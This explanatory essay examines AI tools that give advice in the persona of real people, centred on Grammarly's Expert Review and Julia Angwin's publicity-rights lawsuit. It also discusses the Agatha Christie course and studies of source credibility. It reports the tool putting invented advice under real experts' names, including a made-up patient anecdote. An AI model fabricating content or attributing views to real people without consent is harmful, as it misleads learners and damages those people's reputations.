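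In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, the investigative reporter Angwin (2026) describes an AI-generated comment that appeared under her name on a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' private information to Facebook. The comment suggested replacing the first sentence with a story about a patient called Laura, whom the AI had made up. Inventing a patient is a serious offence in journalism.

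Beginners are the most likely to accept such advice. Suppose a chatbot speaking as Stephen King tells the warehouse worker to open her cover letter with engines growling in the dark. She might ignore that suggestion from an anonymous chatbot, since a hiring manager wants to know what she has done. But she has never had an editor and may not feel able to overrule King.

Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, first responded to the complaints by letting experts opt out by email. That helped only people who knew the tool used their names, and there was no public list of those names. On 11 March the company announced it was disabling the feature, and Angwin filed her suit the same day. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026), the announcement came before the suit.

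### Was it attribution or impersonation?

Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised for the feature but defended its legality. In The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, he told the editor Nilay Patel that the tool had only credited its sources. He said each suggestion named and linked to a published work that had inspired it, which is what writers want when others use their ideas. He also said the names came straight from popular language models, so users could get the same result by asking ChatGPT which experts should review a draft and what they would say.

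The comparison with ChatGPT is partly fair. Newton accepts that any chatbot will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" if a user asks, without his permission or any payment to him. He still thinks Grammarly behaved worse, because it turned this ability into a product and charged for it. Someone who asks a chatbot to imitate Newton also knows that she is getting an imitation, but Grammarly offered the names unprompted, so its users may not have known.

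The claim about attribution is weaker. A credit normally tells readers where an idea came from, but the advice under Patel's name was to add emotional words to a headline, and he had never given advice like that. Grammarly said his podcast had inspired it, though the podcast isn't about editing headlines. Mehrotra replied that people often draw their own conclusions from someone else's work. But as Patel pointed out, a critic who does that presents the conclusion as her own, whereas Grammarly put Patel's name on its advice.

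Mehrotra also conceded that it is very hard to tell from someone's published work how they edit. A finished article doesn't show which sentences its author cut or what she told a colleague to change. The maths tutors raised the same problem, since the model wrote a good guide only after it was given records of experts at work. Expert Review had Angwin's articles, but probably not her comments on other people's drafts.

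The two sides disagree about how clearly Grammarly disclosed this. Mehrotra said that notices at the top and bottom of the panel told users the company had no relationship with the experts. Newton found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page, and saw Kara Swisher's name in blue beside the text with no notice there that an AI had written the comment. Users who clicked would have seen the word "inspired", but only after the names and credentials.

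### What does the lawsuit claim?

Angwin's case doesn't depend on proving that users were fooled. The *Class Action Complaint* makes four claims:

| Claim | What it alleges |
|---|---|
| California's common-law right of publicity | Superhuman used people's identities to its own advantage, without consent, and injured them |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | It knowingly used their names in a product, or to sell one, without consent |
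| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | It used living people's names for trade without written consent |
| Unjust enrichment, as an alternative | It kept money that it would be unfair to let it keep |

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. Schneider, in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, contrasts it with copyright, which concerns whether someone copied a creative work. Mehrotra's reply that Expert Review was not impersonation misses part of the claim, because a company can use a person's name commercially without pretending to be that person. His better argument is that a law against every mention of a name would make it impossible to discuss anyone's work. The court may have to decide whether the names were more like citations or part of what Grammarly was selling.

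The court may also have to decide how much the names were worth. The complaint alleges that Superhuman earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included Expert Review, while Mehrotra says hardly anyone used the feature. If he is right, few people paid for Grammarly because of Angwin's name. That could limit any award based on profits, but it wouldn't show that using her name was lawful.

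Angwin is seeking damages, the profits from the feature and an order against further violations. She is suing on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, a group she estimates at hundreds of people, but she needs the court's approval to represent them. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed the case under Judge John G. Koeltl in New York and reported no ruling.

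### How does the law protect the living and the dead?

Legal protection in the United States varies by state. LegalReader quotes Angwin as saying that at least 25 states have publicity laws like New York's, and she has called for a federal right.

Courts have already let some claims against AI companies go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a suit over AI copies of people's voices. The court dismissed the copyright claims about the AI voices because they were new recordings that only mimicked the originals, but it allowed claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. Expert Review's comments were also new, so copyright might not have covered them either. Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) describes an appeals court ruling that let a reality-television contestant pursue a California claim over an app that swaps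 users' faces with celebrities'. Both rulings came early in the cases, so neither decided whether the company had broken the law.

The dead have less protection. New York's section 50 covers "any living person", so it doesn't help the heirs of Sagan or bell hooks. Separate laws let heirs control some commercial uses of a dead person's identity, for 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York. These laws apply only if the identity had commercial value, which may exclude an obscure academic, and they can also depend on where and when the person died. New York also has rules on digital replicas of dead performers.

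English law gives people no general right to control the use of their name or face, though a living celebrity can sue if a company falsely suggests an endorsement. Copyright gives an author's writing stronger protection, which lasts for 70 years after the year of death. Christie died in 1976, so her estate will control most of her words until the end of 2046. A company needs the estate's permission to use long passages from her books, even if it never shows her face.

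### The Agatha Christie course

BBC Maestro had that permission when it released its crime writing course in 2025. An actor performed the lessons, and AI gave her Christie's likeness. The script was fixed and drew on Christie's own words, so the course covers how to plant a clue but not later developments such as e-books. Students can't ask questions or get feedback on their chapters. By the definitions used here, the course is closer to a filmed lecture than to an AI mentor.

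The course still raises objections because only Christie's estate agreed to it, and she could hardly have foreseen it. Heirs may know a writer's wishes better than anyone else, but they can also earn money from a decision the writer might have hated. Christie was famously wary of publicity, so permission to print her advice on writing is weak evidence that she would have wanted to deliver it on screen.

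The performance also hides where each sentence came from. If an editor joins a sentence from an autobiography to one from a letter written 20 years earlier, both can be accurate while the combination suggests a method that Christie never taught. Gaps and dates would warn the reader of a book of quotations, but on film one sentence runs into the next in the same voice. A transcript with a source for each passage would solve most of this problem.

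### Would consent, disclosure or a script have helped?

People may object to AI mentors that imitate famous people for any of three reasons. Misleading learners about the source of the advice harms the learners. Imitating someone without their consent wrongs that person, even if every learner knows the advice comes from an AI. Attributing views to someone who doesn't hold them can harm that person's reputation and anyone who later relies on the attribution.

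| Wrong | Does consent remove it? | Does clear disclosure remove it? | Does a fixed script of the person's own words remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading the learner | No, since learners may still think the person wrote the advice | Yes, if they notice and understand it | Mostly, though they may think the person gave the performance |
| Using a person without consent | Yes, if the person agreed; less clearly if only the heirs did | No | No |
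| Putting false views on record | Only if the person checks what the AI says | Partly, because people can copy the words without the label | Mostly, if the editing preserves the meaning |

Superhuman's first remedy, the opt-out, was a poor substitute for consent because it treated silence as agreement. Even consent would not have made the comments sound like Angwin. In *First Grammarly cloned me without permission*, Wes Fenlon (2026), a journalist whom Grammarly had also named, reports that another AI company later offered him $2,000 for permission to clone him. If someone accepts such an offer and never sees the clone's replies, the company has consent, but the clone can still express opinions that person doesn't hold.

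Disclosure works best while the learner is looking at the screen. If a writer pasted Angwin's "Laura" paragraph into an article, Grammarly's "inspired by" label would not appear there, and readers would have no warning that the patient was invented. This would harm the article more than it would harm Angwin.

A company can combine AI conversation with a person's own words. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind. He told Times Higher Education that Rebind pays experts for such commentary and works it word for word into conversations with readers. Kaag has a stake in the product, but his description shows how a company could largely avoid all three wrongs. The method is expensive, though, and requires a living expert to record the commentary.

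Superhuman says it now wants experts to build AI versions of themselves and share the revenue. Mehrotra told Patel that its store already splits revenue 70/30. An editor who wrote down how she edits would give the AI better material than her articles do, and she would have a reason to check what it told people.

### Does a famous teacher help people learn?

Kaag thinks Grammarly used scholars' names to make its feedback feel more credible. Whether that works, and whether it helps anyone, depends on how the names affect learners' motivation, their trust in the advice, and how much they learn. Any one of these can increase without the others.

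The best-known study of AI instructors like these appeared in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT tested lessons from AI-generated instructors, based on people whom learners might like or admire, with 134 participants. The more participants liked or admired the instructor, the more motivation and positive feelings they reported, but the instructor's identity did not improve test scores. Talking copies of celebrities were also new then, which may have added to the enthusiasm. The result supports using famous faces to get people started, but not to make lessons more effective.

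In a 1951 experiment on trust, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles and changed only the named source. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its source for some students and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across four topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's view was about 23% with a trusted source and 7% with a distrusted one. Both groups learned the facts equally well. After four weeks the difference in opinion had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

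Oppenheimer's advantage over *Pravda* was probably larger than King's would be over an unnamed chatbot, because few readers regard a chatbot as enemy propaganda. Labels can also affect trust without affecting persuasion, as Cheng and colleagues found when they told some people that a reply came from an AI.

Researchers could test this directly by giving writers the same comments under King's name, an unknown editor's name or no name. Some of the comments should be bad, because otherwise a name that made people accept everything would look helpful.

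Suppose the warehouse worker gets ten comments, of which six are good and four are bad. These invented figures show what could happen:

| Name on the comments | Good comments accepted | Bad comments accepted | Bad share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% of 6 = 4.2 | 30% of 4 = 1.2 | 22% |
| Stephen King | 90% of 6 = 5.4 | 60% of 4 = 2.4 | 31% |

King's name leads her to accept more good advice, but also twice as much bad advice. Her letter might get better or worse, depending on how much damage the bad comments do. The researchers should also have her write another letter alone, because she could follow King's supposed advice without learning to write.

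### The case for famous personas

The best argument for these personas is that many people don't use the help they have. Nearly half the students in the academic English course never opened their feedback, and most of the Tennessee pupils seldom asked their AI tutor anything. If a famous character persuaded such people to start asking questions and keep asking them, they might learn more even if the character taught no better than an ordinary chatbot. Visitors to the Workers' Museum generally preferred the character who would talk about anything to the one who kept saying he didn't know.

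Personas could also lead people to writing they would never otherwise open. Mehrotra said authors had told him they wanted to stay in touch with readers who had finished their books, and Grammarly described Expert Review as a way to discover scholarship. Dead authors offer even more to discover, and consent is hardly an issue for one as long dead as Quintilian, who taught in Rome in the first century. The warehouse worker is unlikely to pick up his twelve books on public speaking, but she might ask a Quintilian persona how to begin her talk. If it replied with a relevant passage and told her where to find it, she would have discovered a useful book by asking her own question.

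This argument holds only if the passage is real and the worker can find it. Models are unreliable at matching quotations to authors, so the system should search the text instead of relying on the model's memory.

An ordinary chatbot could also find and explain the passage without pretending to be Quintilian. Researchers could offer both versions and count how many people ask a second question, open the book and give a better talk afterwards. The character would be worth having if it got more people to do those things without making them more likely to accept bad advice.
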